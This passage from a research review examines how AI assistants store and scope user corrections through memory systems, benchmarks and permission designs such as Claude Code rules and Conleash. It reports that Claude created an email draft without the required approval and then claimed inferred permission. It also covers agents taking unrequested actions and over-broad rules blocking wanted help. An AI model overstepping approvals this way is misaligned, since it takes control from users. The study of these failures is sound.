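Prompts can do better than telling models to ignore memories by default. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated method that repeatedly revised a prompt based on the models' mistakes. The resulting prompt told models to sort memories into directly relevant, contextually relevant and irrelevant, and it struck a better balance than a prompt written from the scoring rules.

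Not every reminder helps, though. Feng and colleagues collected failures from a commercial assistant and found that telling models to judge whether each memory applied lowered the share of cases they got entirely right from 48 to 13%. Their own remedy uses Bayes' rule, which the assistant could also use to weigh the possible scopes of a correction:

*P*(intent | request, memories) ∝ *P*(request | intent, memories) × *P*(intent | memories)

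The model considers several things the user might want, such as an answer based on the preference or a general one. For each, it predicts how the user would have phrased the request and compares that with what they wrote. Someone who wanted lively music probably wouldn't have asked for help falling asleep. This method got 73% of the commercial failures entirely right. On the benchmark's hardest written task, which involves several preferences at once, it got only 24%, compared with 7% for the best alternative.

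*MemAdapter* (Ning, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses imagined cases somewhat as C3PO does, but when the model answers rather than in training. For each memory, the model lists tasks where the memory might come up and what it could justify in each. The model then writes limits on how the memory can be used for the current request and checks its answer against them. If the user is a cardiologist, for example, the model may use technical language but should not let the user's profession decide which treatment is best for a patient.

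In tests on *PersistBench* with five memory systems, this method reduced failures in which memory made the model too agreeable by 21 to 31 percentage points. Failures from unrelated memories, which are closer to overgeneralizing a correction, fell by 3 to 10.5 points with four systems and rose by half a point with the fifth. A simpler filter led to fewer failures from unrelated memories with four of the five systems, but with three of them it also increased failures to use helpful memories by 4 to 7 points.

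On another benchmark, MemAdapter improved the overall scores of GPT-5.6-sol, a stronger model. But with three of the five memory systems, it lowered the model's accuracy by 4 to 9 points in cases where the model should have used personal memories. Caution about memory can therefore reduce useful personalization even in a strong model.

### Learning from users when memory helps

Yoon and colleagues suggest that models apply users' preferences too often because training rewards following preferences but rarely teaches when not to apply them. Developers could correct this with a reward model, which scores answers during training, but only if its scores match what users want.

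In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people supplied their own ChatGPT requests and personal memories, then compared an answer that used the memories with one that didn't. When the model had ordinary instructions, they preferred the answer with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%. With instructions to personalize as much as possible, they preferred the answer with memory in 34.6% and the one without in 49.3%. The researchers had chosen pairs in which memory made a substantial difference, so the results don't show how often memory helps in general.

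Automatic judges chose answers with memory much more often than users did. Where users had a clear preference, they chose the answer with memory 45% of the time, compared with 67% for a language model acting as judge and 81% for an existing reward model that had access to the memories. Training an assistant with such a judge could teach it to overuse what it remembers.

The researchers built an alternative from the users' choices. A language model first proposed features that might explain the choices, including length, relevance of the memories, and unjustified assumptions about the user. A regression then estimated a weight for each feature. The resulting model correctly predicted 72.8% of clear preferences among people whose choices were not used to build it, compared with 58.1% for the language-model judge. When people were given their clear choices again three days later, they chose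 the same option 73.9% of the time, so there may be little room for improvement.

However, the two features with the largest weights, the number of headings and answer length, were unrelated to memory. An assistant trained on these scores might learn to write longer answers with more headings. The researchers have not yet trained an assistant this way, so it is unknown whether better predictions would improve its use of memory.

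### From style to action

Most of this evidence concerns what an assistant writes rather than whether it should act. The tests involve coffee orders, irrelevant personal details and jokes in formal letters. Pulipaka and colleagues explicitly exclude tool-using agents, and the reward model covers only single replies. The feedback about Python is the closest to a complaint about initiative, since it is an objection to explanations nobody requested. Li and colleagues tested initiative preferences over months and found that these also carry over from one context to another.

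A judge can spot an emoji in a letter to a tax official, but can't spot a warning that the assistant left out. Tests of initiative therefore need planned situations where the assistant could usefully act, like those in *KnowU-Bench*.

Filtering out a relevant memory can do more harm when that memory is a correction. If a filter drops Ruth's preference for a humorous tone, she gets a duller email, but if it drops her objection to rewriting, the assistant repeats the fault she complained about. A filter that discards most helpful memories to keep out irrelevant ones would therefore handle corrections poorly.

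Initiative may be easier to control than style because an assistant can treat the decision to act as a choice from a fixed set of options. The models tested by Lu and colleagues did much better when choosing from prepared replies than when writing their own. Before changing anything, the assistant could choose an initiative level for the action based on Ruth's correction and the current situation. If it chose "suggest", the software around the model could block the edit until she approved it. This would not prevent every error, since even the best model chose wrongly in a third of pairs.

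## Remembering a preference together with its context

When Ruth's assistant finds the second faulty function on Tuesday, its language model can use Monday's complaint only if it is in the prompt. That depends on the memory system, the software that saves parts of earlier conversations and adds some of them to later prompts. Li and colleagues describe three stages between a complaint and later behavior. First, the memory system has to acquire the preference by turning the user's reactions into stored knowledge. When a decision comes up, the assistant has to select the right setting from what the memory supplies, then apply it in what it writes and does.

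A system can lose a correction when it selects what to save. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes a memory system that does not store corrections relevant only to the current task, so that temporary instructions don't become permanent. The memory-writing instructions in *MemBubble* (2026) similarly exclude one-off requests and momentary emotions but keep any limits the user sets. These filters prevent some overgeneralization, but they have to classify a correction's scope before any further evidence arrives. If a filter discards "stop doing that" as relevant only to the report, the assistant will have no record of it to reinterpret when Ruth objects to a rephrased message a week later. Saving the complaint and marking its scope as uncertain would avoid this.

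### Four users over four months

Li and colleagues built MemPABench, a benchmark from October 2026, to test all three stages. An assistant works for four simulated users over four months of their jobs and private lives, using 83 tools for tasks like sending messages, paying bills and changing calendars. Each user has 14 interaction preferences, such as how long replies should be and what the assistant may do without approval. Every preference has one setting for work and one for personal matters, for a total of 28 settings per user. Ten of the preferences have two options and four have three, so an assistant choosing at random would be right 45.2% of the time.

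The notation *p*(*u*, *c*, *a*, *t*) labels each setting with a user, context, attribute and time. If Monday's complaint was about added work, its labels are Ruth, work, task expansion and Monday. Omitting each label causes a different mistake. Without the user, an assistant that Ruth shares with Tom would hold back on his reports too. Without the context, it would hold back when planning her vacation. Without the attribute, it might start asking before it pays for groceries, which she never complained about. Without the time, it would keep following the complaint after she changed her mind.

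The benchmark's labels are still coarse. Ruth's report and her team's code both count as work, so even a perfect score would not show that an assistant can treat them differently.

Each simulated user has 99 sessions with the assistant. In 94 of them, the assistant can finish its task only by making a choice about one preference, and the user then reacts. In one work session, for example, the assistant texts a woman named Carla without checking first, and the user replies that it must check before sending anything to another person. The other five sessions follow a script in which something the assistant does has a bad result and the user changes one setting.

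After the last session, the assistant gets a new task for each of the 28 settings, with access to its memory but not to the original conversations. It has to pick a setting from a list before it continues. Li and colleagues run every test three times.

The test is easier than ordinary use in two ways. The simulated users react clearly whether the assistant gets a preference right or wrong, while real users often stay silent. Two people who read a sample of 112 sessions judged that the reactions revealed the preference in 99.3% of cases. The assistant also gets a list of options when it has to choose, whereas Ruth's assistant would have to notice for itself that whether to mention the second function is a choice about initiative.

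### What the memory systems added

Li and colleagues tested four language models with four memory systems. One system condenses older conversations into a single text file, which the model reads in full every time. The other three search a store for entries that resemble the user's latest message and add at most ten of them to the prompt. Simple RAG stores the raw messages, while Mem0 and MemOS have a language model process them first. For comparison, the researchers also ran the models without memory, and with the correct setting written into the prompt.

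| What the model had | Right setting | Right in both contexts | Right before and after a change | One context's setting carried into the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% | 6.0% |
| Single file | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% | 26.9% |
| Simple RAG | 49.9% | 20.8% | 15.0% | 6.9% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% | 22.2% | 14.2% | 4.6% |
| MemOS | 50.0% | 19.9% | 10.8% | 7.4% |
| The correct setting | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.3% | Not reported |

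Only the file clearly helped the models choose. With it, they scored 9.6 points higher than with no memory (95% interval 3.9 to 15.6). Even after 99 sessions of clear feedback, the three search systems did no better than a model with no memory of the user.

Greater general ability did not help either. GPT-5.6-Sol ranks highest of the three models with a score on a general capability index, but chose the right setting least often, averaging 49.8% across the four memory systems. Qwen3.8-27B did best, with 56.0%.

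The second and fourth columns of figures cover only the 18 of 56 combinations of user and preference whose settings differ between work and personal life. An assistant that always used the same setting in both contexts would score zero in the second column, although it could be right half the time. This helps explain how the file could improve the overall score without helping the models tell the contexts apart. With the file, the models got both contexts right less often than with no memory, but with only 18 pairs this difference could be due to chance. The increase in settings carried from one context into the other is unlikely to be due to chance, with a 95% interval of 10.2 to 31.9 points.

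In the other 38 combinations, the user wants the same setting at work and at home, so carrying it over gives the right answer. The file's overall advantage therefore depends partly on how common such matches are, which the benchmark doesn't measure among real people. Li and colleagues based the users on four television characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*. They took most settings from transcripts, but chose 25 of the 112 themselves where the evidence was weak or missing. The 68% match rate reflects how scriptwriters wrote four comic characters and how the researchers interpreted them. Among people whose preferences differ more between work and home, a memory that ignores context would help less.

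### Finding the reminder but not the objection

Search systems can store a correction and still fail to find it. Li and colleagues sampled the models' prompts from just before they chose, and had two instances of another model, Claude Opus 5.5, judge whether the prompts included a preference that applied. They did in only 7 of 334 cases with the three search systems, compared with 60 of 111 with the file. The search systems mostly returned details of earlier tasks, such as what the assistant had done, when and for whom.

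In one case, the assistant had sent User B a reminder at work without being asked, and User B objected. Later, another event gave the assistant a reason to contact them. All four memories contained the objection, but only the file supplied it to the model, which correctly chose to stay silent. Simple RAG returned the earlier reminder without the objection, while Mem0 and MemOS returned other details about the user's tasks. With all three, the model chose to contact User B again.

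The retrieved reminder may not have caused the mistake, because the model, GPT-5.6-Sol, chose to make contact in 88% of such tests even without memory. But a record that includes the assistant's action and omits the user's reaction is misleading, because the action can look like a precedent.

Ruth's complaint would be just as hard to find. When she asks for a spelling check of her message to Tom, a search for similar text may return Monday's request for one but miss "Stop doing that", which mentions neither spelling nor writing.

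The memory system could store the complaint together with the action that prompted it, so that a search for either would return both. The assistant could also search a second time, based on the decision it was about to make rather than the user's request. Before rephrasing the message, it would look for anything Ruth had said about changes to her wording. Li and colleagues tested only searches based on the user's messages, so we don't know how much the second search would help.

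### Keeping the rule but losing its context

The file avoids this problem because the model reads all of it, but it can leave out where a rule applies. In User B's personal life, the assistant handled three errands in one reply, and a cheap overnight flight went unbooked. User B told it to "work on just the first item and keep the rest waiting." But at work, User B wanted all topics handled together in an organized reply.

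The memory file recorded the one-at-a-time rule under a general heading. When User B corrected the assistant in a work session, the file recorded the correction only as an exception for closely related items. In a later test at work, three of the four models applied the personal rule in all three attempts.

If Ruth's assistant files "no unrequested changes" under "General rules" instead of "Ruth's own writing", the heading alone widens the rule, and the assistant may also stop mentioning faults in the code. The summary would look reasonable to anyone who had not seen the original exchange. Even a correct heading might not prevent this, since Lu and colleagues found that models that could see a preference about coffee, film or similar matters used it in both situations in 71 to 92% of pairs.

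The file differs from the search systems both in how it summarizes conversations and in how the model reads it, so the comparison does not show that reading everything is better than searching. To separate the two effects, researchers could let a model read everything Mem0 had stored, or search the file for relevant lines. A file that works after four months might become too long, or lose too much detail, after several years.

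### Results for initiative and autonomy

Five of the 14 preferences belong to a group called initiative and autonomy. They concern added work, acting without approval, contacting the user when no request is open, how many options to offer, and whether to keep trying after hitting an obstacle. Random guessing would be right in 46.7% of these tests. The results below average the published figures over the four models.

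| User | No memory | Single file |
|---|---|---|
| User A | 20.8% | 42.5% |
| User B | 57.5% | 83.3% |
| User C | 49.2% | 47.5% |
| User D | 51.7% | 62.5% |
| Average | 44.8% | 59.0% |

The file helped more here than it did across all 14 preferences. The search systems again made little difference, averaging 44.0 to 46.0%. Without memory, the models did far worse than chance for User A, which means their default behavior was often the opposite of what this user wanted. The file roughly doubled the number of correct choices for User A, but the models were still wrong more often than right.

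User C's average hides large differences between models. The file raised GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy from 46.7% to 66.7% and lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 53.3% to 36.7%. Each model had built up its own history with the user, so the same kind of memory could contain different evidence.

Without memory, the models' defaults depended on the kind of initiative. They chose not to add work in 83 to 100% of tests, but chose to contact the user unprompted in 82 to 88%. The models differed more on autonomy. DeepSeek-V4-Flash always chose the middle setting, which lets it draft and make routine changes but requires approval for important changes and anything that affects other people. Qwen3.8-27B chose full autonomy in 67% of tests. A single "proactivity" setting could not correct all these defaults, since a user might want more added work but fewer messages.

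Li and colleagues report accuracy only for the group as a whole, so we can't tell which of the five preferences the file improved. They do show that models were less accurate on preferences about actions than on preferences about how replies read. With the file, models chose correctly for 54.3% of preferences about actions and 62.9% of those about replies.

### From the right choice to the right behavior

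When the prompt contained the correct setting, the models nearly always chose it, so they can follow a preference when told which one applies. This test is very easy, since the model only has to copy the answer, but it shows that most errors arose earlier, when the model had to find the preference and decide whether it applied.

Models did not always follow a setting they had correctly chosen. A language model rated how well each response followed the chosen setting, from 1 to 5. For five of the settings, only 60% of correctly chosen cases scored at least 4, compared with 95% for the others. The five included short replies, hiding the reasons for an answer, and asking for missing information. One model chose the setting that told it to ask for each missing detail separately, then filled in two details of a calendar entry itself. The user, who had not yet decided when to arrive, complained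 that it should have asked.

The settings for autonomy, added work and unprompted contact were not among the five. Software around the model helps enforce its choice of autonomy level. In one session, User D asked the assistant to add art classes to the calendar and email the studio to enroll. The assistant chose the middle level, so the software let it make the calendar entry but held the email until User D approved it. This protects the user only if the model chooses the right level. If it had wrongly chosen full autonomy, the software would have sent the email without waiting for approval.

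### Storing the conditions with the preference

Several memory systems from 2026 record where a preference applies. In *HabitusMem*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write each memory in four parts: a claim about the user, the evidence for it, its scope, and whether it is still active. For Ruth, the claim might be that she doesn't want her wording changed without her permission. The evidence would be the complaint and the paragraph she restored, the scope would be her own writing, and the status would be active.

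On a benchmark of personalized questions, two agents using these records answered 53.7% and 48.4% correctly, nearly five points more than with the best of five other compact memory systems. The labels for evidence, scope and status accounted for less than half of this gain. When the researchers trained a version on the same material without them, accuracy fell by only 1.3 and 1.9 points.

They also built small tests of the labels themselves, with ten questions for each situation. In some situations, the user had a preference that applied only when they were with a partner. In others, the user had replaced or withdrawn a preference.

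| Situation | Qwen3.5, labeled records | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, labeled records | Qwen3.5, plain records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference holds only with partner; partner is present | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Preference holds only with partner; user is alone | 10/10 | 2/10 | 7/10 |
| User has replaced the preference | 9/10 | 9/10 | 8/10 |
| User has withdrawn the preference | 1/10 | 2/10 | 0/10 |

The labeled records correctly stated the condition about the partner in all ten cases, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash mostly didn't apply it. The records also marked every withdrawn preference as withdrawn, but both models usually kept using it. The preferences were about things like tea, so the tests don't show what would happen if Ruth withdrew an objection to rewriting. They do show that a model may not follow a limit even when the memory system records it correctly.

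Labels also don't help if the search misses the memory. *EvoMemState* (Xiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested cases in which the right answer depended on several related memories, and three existing systems failed to retrieve the full set in 58 to 62% of them. The paper's own system records each fact's scope and whether it is still valid, and links facts that update or conflict with each other. A search first finds similar facts, then follows the links. If Ruth's objection were linked to the rewriting she objected to, a search that found one would also find the other.

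A second model selects the retrieved facts that apply to the current request and weights each one. In tests with two small models, this system clearly improved how the agent used memories. It less consistently improved the agent's decisions about when to use them, which are closer to the question of scope. Accuracy on those decisions was 47.7% with one model, against 42.8% for the best alternative, and 53.1% with the other, slightly below the best alternative's 54.5%.

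Conditions may also need to change as an assistant learns. In *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents, each memory has conditions for when to use it and when to avoid it. After an agent uses a memory, a check compares these conditions with what the agent could observe before it acted. If the memory did not fit, the check can add a new condition for avoiding it. Ruth's assistant could likewise add "not for code comments" if her objection had kept it from correcting a comment she wanted fixed. To do this, the assistant would need a record of what it had held back.

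Zhou and colleagues also check what the agent does. Their add-on, TellOnce, turns a correction into a rule with a scope, conditions and exceptions. Where possible, it also writes an automatic check that the agent has followed the rule. Before activating the check, TellOnce generates examples that follow the rule, break it or fall outside it, and a separate model call must label them correctly. For Ruth, correcting a spelling mistake would follow the rule, rewriting her sentence would break it, and repairing a function would fall outside it.

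The researchers first measured how much such checks could help by averaging six models' results on 19 coding tasks based on real corrections.

| What the agent had | Share of applicable preferences followed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
| All rules as text | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules as text | 54.0% |
| Relevant rules with explicit scope and checks | 70.1% |

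Selecting the relevant rules did not help on its own. Adding explicit scope and checks did help, but the researchers added both at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

They then tested the complete system on new tasks, after simulated users had corrected the agents on earlier ones. It had the lowest rate of violated preferences for all three models on both benchmarks, but the size of the improvement varied. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol violated 39.2% of preferences with TellOnce and 81.5% with the best alternative. On the other, its rate fell only from 15.6% to 12.6%.

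These rates mainly show whether agents repeat faults that users have already corrected. An agent could score well and still apply the rules too widely, for example by leaving Ruth's code alone because of her complaint about the report. Task scores stayed about the same, which suggests that the rules did not make the agents much worse at the work users had requested. But task scores can't show whether the agents stopped offering unrequested help that users would have liked.

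## Writing the scope into rules and asking the user

TellOnce relies on a model to work out where a correction applies. Users can also write the limits themselves, or the assistant can ask about them. Existing software limits the scope of written rules in four main ways, and each would handle Monday's complaint badly in some respect.

| What limits the rule | A rule Ruth might write | Problem |
|---|---|---|
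| Place | No rewriting in the folder of client reports | It misses her message to Tom |
| Tool and argument | No use of the editing tool on report files | It also blocks spelling corrections |
| Duration | No rewriting for the rest of this session | The assistant may rewrite next week's report |
| Consequence | Never send anything to other people | It doesn't cover rewriting |

### Where Claude Code would keep the complaint

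Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, keeps written guidance for the model separate from permission rules that software enforces. If Ruth typed "stop doing that", the model might add it to its "auto memory", which Anthropic describes as notes the model writes from the user's corrections and preferences. Anthropic says these notes apply to one "working tree", meaning one working copy of a project's files. If Ruth kept her reports and her code in the same project, the model would read the note when working on either. If she drafted the message to Tom in another project, the model would not read it. How far her complaint reached would depend on where she keeps her files, regardless of what she meant.

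Ruth could also write the instruction herself, in a file named CLAUDE.md. It would apply to all her projects if she put the file in her home folder. In a project's shared folder, it would apply to everyone on the project, so the agent would stop rewriting Tom's prose for him too. A private version of the file covers only her own work on that project, and a rule that lists file paths loads only when the agent works with matching files. According to Anthropic, the file that holds a setting also determines who the setting applies to.

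The model treats all of this as guidance and may not follow it. If Ruth's personal rules forbid rewriting and the project's rules tell the agent to polish release notes, the model may follow either, because neither set overrides the other. Anthropic recommends instructions that are specific enough to check, such as "Use 2-space indentation" instead of "Format code properly". "Correct my spelling but leave my sentences alone" would meet that standard, unlike "stop doing that".

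Permission rules are stricter because the program around the model applies them. In the system Anthropic describes, a rule can allow an action, deny it or require the user's approval. Each rule names a tool and can add details such as a file path, web domain or command. These rules work better for an objection to a particular command than for Monday's complaint. Correcting a spelling mistake and rewriting a paragraph both edit the same file, so a rule against editing the report would also stop the work Ruth had asked for.

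Even with commands, a rule can cover too little or too much. A rule against commands that begin with "git push", which uploads changes to shared code, misses the same upload if the agent puts an option between "git" and "push". A rule against all commands for Amazon's cloud service also blocks a harmless command that lists stored files, even if the user has specifically allowed it. Deny rules take priority over ask rules, and ask rules over allow rules, however specific each one is. A user therefore can't forbid something broadly with these rules and then make a few exceptions.

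### Lasting approvals and one-time refusals

When Claude Code wants to run a command, the user can usually answer "Yes", "No", or "Yes, and don't ask again" for commands of that kind. A saved approval for a command holds in later sessions in the same code repository, while an approval for editing files ends with the session. The program offers these longer approvals only when the prompt can show everything they would allow.

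A user who answers "No" can add a comment, which the model receives as the reason for the refusal, but has to write a separate deny rule to make the refusal permanent. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting a whole approach. Without that choice, the model has to infer which one the user meant by a "No" without a comment.

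Other assistants give users different places to record an objection, and sometimes none. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In the Claude chatbot, users could set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". If Ruth objected to an email draft she hadn't requested, choosing "Blocked" would also stop the drafts she did request. Claude did not always ask when a permission was set to "Needs approval". In one test, it created an email draft without asking, then told the researchers it had inferred permission from their prompt.

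Codex combines approval modes with fixed policies and a sandbox that limits what the agent can reach, according to Ting Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* A lasting refusal would naturally go in the fixed policies. Codex users can also have a model review actions for them, but Michael and Roesner found that users could turn this on only for all tools in a session at once. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked before every action that a permission covered and had no setting for approving actions in advance. The researchers found no permissions to set in ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, so someone who objected to an action there could only tell the model.

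Most of the commercial agents let users change permissions later, but only six of the 21 research designs that Michael and Roesner reviewed clearly did. Two others turned users' decisions into lasting rules without letting users prevent or reverse this. Michael and Roesner object that this approach assumes a single decision will hold in all future circumstances.

### Rules about consequences

Buying coffee, booking a flight and renting a server use different tools, but they all spend money. If Ruth wrote "ask before spending money", the rule could cover her groceries, her team's code and any tools she installs later. To get the same coverage from a rule that names tools, she would need to know every tool that can spend money.

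To apply such a rule, software has to work out the consequences of using each tool. Yan built a program in which a language model classifies tools from their names, descriptions and inputs. On 100 unseen tools, the program matched human annotators on the main type of action 90% of the time, but on the full set of action labels only 69% of the time. Yan also simulated rules that each forbade one type of action. These rules failed to block 14% of the tools they should have blocked, and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Even a clearly worded rule can therefore be applied both too narrowly and too broadly when a model has to sort the cases.

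The program labels tools rather than individual uses, so a tool that can save or send an email has the same labels in both cases. But an agent may have permission to read a document but not to send it, so *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) calls for a new decision whenever information passes to another service or person.

Consequence categories can also be too broad. "Send or publish information" covers both replying to a dinner invitation and announcing publicly that you are away from home. The categories don't fit every objection, either. Rewriting Ruth's paragraph spent no money and sent nothing to anyone. If she objected because the words were hers, she would need a rule about ownership, which none of Yan's four categories covers.

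### Approving each action or setting rules first

In August 2026, Yan tested how well people can limit an agent with these categories. The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in the software industry. They all supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant sorted email, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them.

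The participants used one of three permission designs:

- 34 people approved or denied every action.
- 44 people had a model that let eight actions run and asked them about the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones.
- 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. Five actions fit none of these categories and ran automatically.

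People who wrote rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who had to approve each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points lower than that of people with the model reviewer, but this difference was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple tests. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they did not reliably save time compared with approving each action once Yan included the time spent setting them.

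Participants postponed most of the decisions, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. When the assistant then asked about unrequested actions, participants approved two thirds of them.

| Unrequested action | Approved every action | Had a model reviewer | Set the rule to "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100% |
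| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| Post publicly about traveling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| All seven actions | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The last column leaves out people who chose "never" or "allow" for the category. Excluding people who chose "never" probably raised its approval rates, but this can't explain the whole result, because 60% of unrequested actions went ahead across everyone who wrote rules, compared with 40% for people who reviewed every action. Yan's data don't show why. People may have felt that choosing "ask" had already dealt with the risk, and then examined each request less critically.

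Letting an unrequested action through was not always a mistake. Nearly everyone approved the call to the airport, and many may have been glad of it. Approvals that contradicted participants' earlier answers are more concerning. Before the simulated day, participants said what they would want an assistant to do in several similar situations. Those who wrote rules later received 56 prompts about unrequested actions of a kind they had said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24. They may have changed their minds after seeing the details, or approved without much thought.

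Firm refusals had a drawback too, because they blocked some actions that the tasks required. Ten of the 16 "never" rules were about private information, where every action in the simulation was unrequested. The published counts imply that the other six rules blocked 11 unrequested actions and 11 required ones. Outside private information, then, "never" was no better than chance at separating unwanted actions from wanted ones, at least if we count every unrequested action as unwanted.

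The coarse categories don't fully explain why people preferred "ask". A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two unrequested actions and nothing else, but 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask". They didn't know what the assistant would try, so it was reasonable to keep the option of saying yes.

### Two answers in the same category

The questions before the simulated day also roughly test whether preferences carry over within a category. Each participant judged two examples in each of the four categories. In the group that went on to write rules, people gave both examples the same answer in 74 of 140 pairs. Both answers were "ask" in 52 of those, so only 22 pairs (16% of the 140) had the same firm answer twice.

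So an assistant that copied a person's answer from one example to the other would have been wrong nearly half the time. But in three of the four categories, one example was part of a task the user had requested and the other was an unrequested extra. For instance, people judged a small fee needed to finish an arrangement, then an optional add-on. Someone who allows the fee and refuses the add-on may have a consistent preference against extras. Both examples described unrequested actions only in the private information category, and the published total combines that category with the other three.

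Copying an answer is also a stricter test than transfer requires, because one answer can help predict another even when the two differ. Yan reports only whether the answers matched, so the appendix can't show how well one predicted the other.

### The limits of the experiment

The participants' own money and messages weren't at risk, and the day took only about 11 minutes. People who live with an agent for months might learn to write better rules, or become more careless about approving requests. The three designs also differed in several ways at once, so we can't attribute the weaker protection to written rules alone.

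After the initial recruitment, Yan recruited more people only for the group that wrote rules, so not everyone was randomly assigned. The main result does not seem to depend on these later recruits. Among the 94 people first randomly assigned, those with rules blocked 25.0 points less than those who approved every action. But this estimate is less precise because only 16 of the 94 had written rules.

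### Building a rule from one decision

Yan's participants had to write rules before seeing any of the actions. Software can instead start with one decision and work out how far to extend it. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for comparing ways of involving users in an agent's permissions, including an assistant that converts a single decision into a broader rule. The system was used to test six assistants in three scenarios with three simulated users, and no design was best in every situation. Yan notes that in these tests a rule that suited one case did not necessarily fit a later one.

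Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, let the user choose how far to extend an approval. Their software, Conleash, describes each action by where its information comes from, where the information goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the action does, such as reading or deleting. An earlier approval covers a new action only if the new action is no broader in any of these respects:

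new ⊑ approved ⇔ (source ⊑ source′) ∧ (destination ⊑ destination′) ∧ (sensitivity ⊑ sensitivity′) ∧ (effects ⊑ effects′)

The symbol ⊑ means "is no broader than", and the primes mark the approved rule. If the agent wants to read a file in Ruth's project, she can approve that file, its folder or the whole project. If she approves the folder, the agent can read other files there without asking, but it needs new approval to delete one or to search her home folder.

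Conleash also handles exceptions better than Claude Code's fixed order of priority. When several rules cover an action, the narrowest ones apply, and if those conflict, the program asks the user. Limits the user states outright, such as "never send files outside this project", override every approval.

Li, Khabra and colleagues compared Conleash with ordinary prompts in a study of 16 people. Participants chose a lasting approval in 13.3% of decisions when it would cover everything a tool could do, and in 46.3% when Conleash offered narrower options. People may be more willing to settle a question in advance when they are looking at a real case and can see where the permission would end. This could also help explain why Yan's participants chose "ask" so often, although the two studies recruited different kinds of people and gave them different tasks.

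The comparison doesn't show whether people chose the right scope. A participant could approve a folder and later regret what the agent read there. The researchers also replayed 50 real sessions with coding agents, and Conleash flagged 278 of the 291 actions that went beyond an earlier approval. But they identified those 291 actions using Conleash's own definition of a boundary, so the test can't show how often users would have wanted to be asked.

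Participants also wrote 48 limits in their own words, and Conleash enforced 45. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague for it to interpret, and "stop doing that" is even vaguer. Conleash can't express time limits such as "allow for today", so Ruth couldn't use it to suspend rewriting until she sends the report.

Showing users how the software has interpreted their words could catch some of these failures. In *AC4A* (2026), a user can write "grant access to calendar for July", then check and edit the resulting permission before it takes effect. Deleting a permission doesn't always remove the access, though, because another permission may overlap with it. Corrections could overlap in the same way. If Ruth lifted her ban on rewriting reports, the assistant might still be unable to rewrite them because of an older rule about client files.

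### "Only here, or everywhere?"

Conleash shows its menu when someone approves an action. After a correction, an assistant could offer a similar choice by asking "only here, or everywhere?" No published study appears to have tested this, so the evidence about approvals is the closest available.

In the worked example about Monday's complaint, the assistant was mainly unsure whether Ruth meant "this document" (probability 0.585) or "all text edits" (0.410). If it asked "only here, or everywhere?", the answer "only here" would settle the matter, but by "everywhere" she might mean everywhere she writes, and the assistant could apply that to code as well and not mention the second function. It would do better to ask "only in this report, or in your other writing too?" If she chose the second option, the probability of "all text edits" would rise to about 0.99.

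Such a question would take Ruth perhaps half a minute, while asking later about the message to Tom would take a minute. The early question therefore saves time if it prevents even one later question, though it may prevent none if she writes little besides this report.

These figures assume that she answers accurately. If she picked the wrong option one time in five, the answer "only in this report" would lower the probability that her complaint covers the message to Tom from 0.415 to 0.15. That is still above the 0.05 threshold from the earlier example, so the assistant should check before rephrasing. Her answers would have to be right about 93% of the time to bring the probability below the threshold.

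People may not be that accurate, especially when they are annoyed. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the Conleash study said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, and Ruth might choose "everywhere" for the same reason. Other users won't want to give a general answer. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4% refused blanket permission and preferred to decide each time. The assistant could ask only when it is unsure of its guess, much as Wu and colleagues suggest for predicted permissions.

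A wide refusal is also harder to judge than a wide approval, because Ruth won't see the help she has lost. Yan suggests showing people examples of what a rule would affect before they choose it. For a refusal, the examples should include useful things the assistant would stop doing. Next to the option "everywhere", the assistant might add "I would also stop fixing faults I find in your code."

The question leaves open whether Ruth still wants suggestions. Asking about that and her reasons would mean answering a three-word complaint with several more questions. The assistant could act on its best guess and state it briefly: "I'll leave your wording in this report alone, but I'll still correct spelling." Ruth then only has to reply if the guess is wrong. The assistant can ask about her other writing later, when the message to Tom gives her an actual example to judge.
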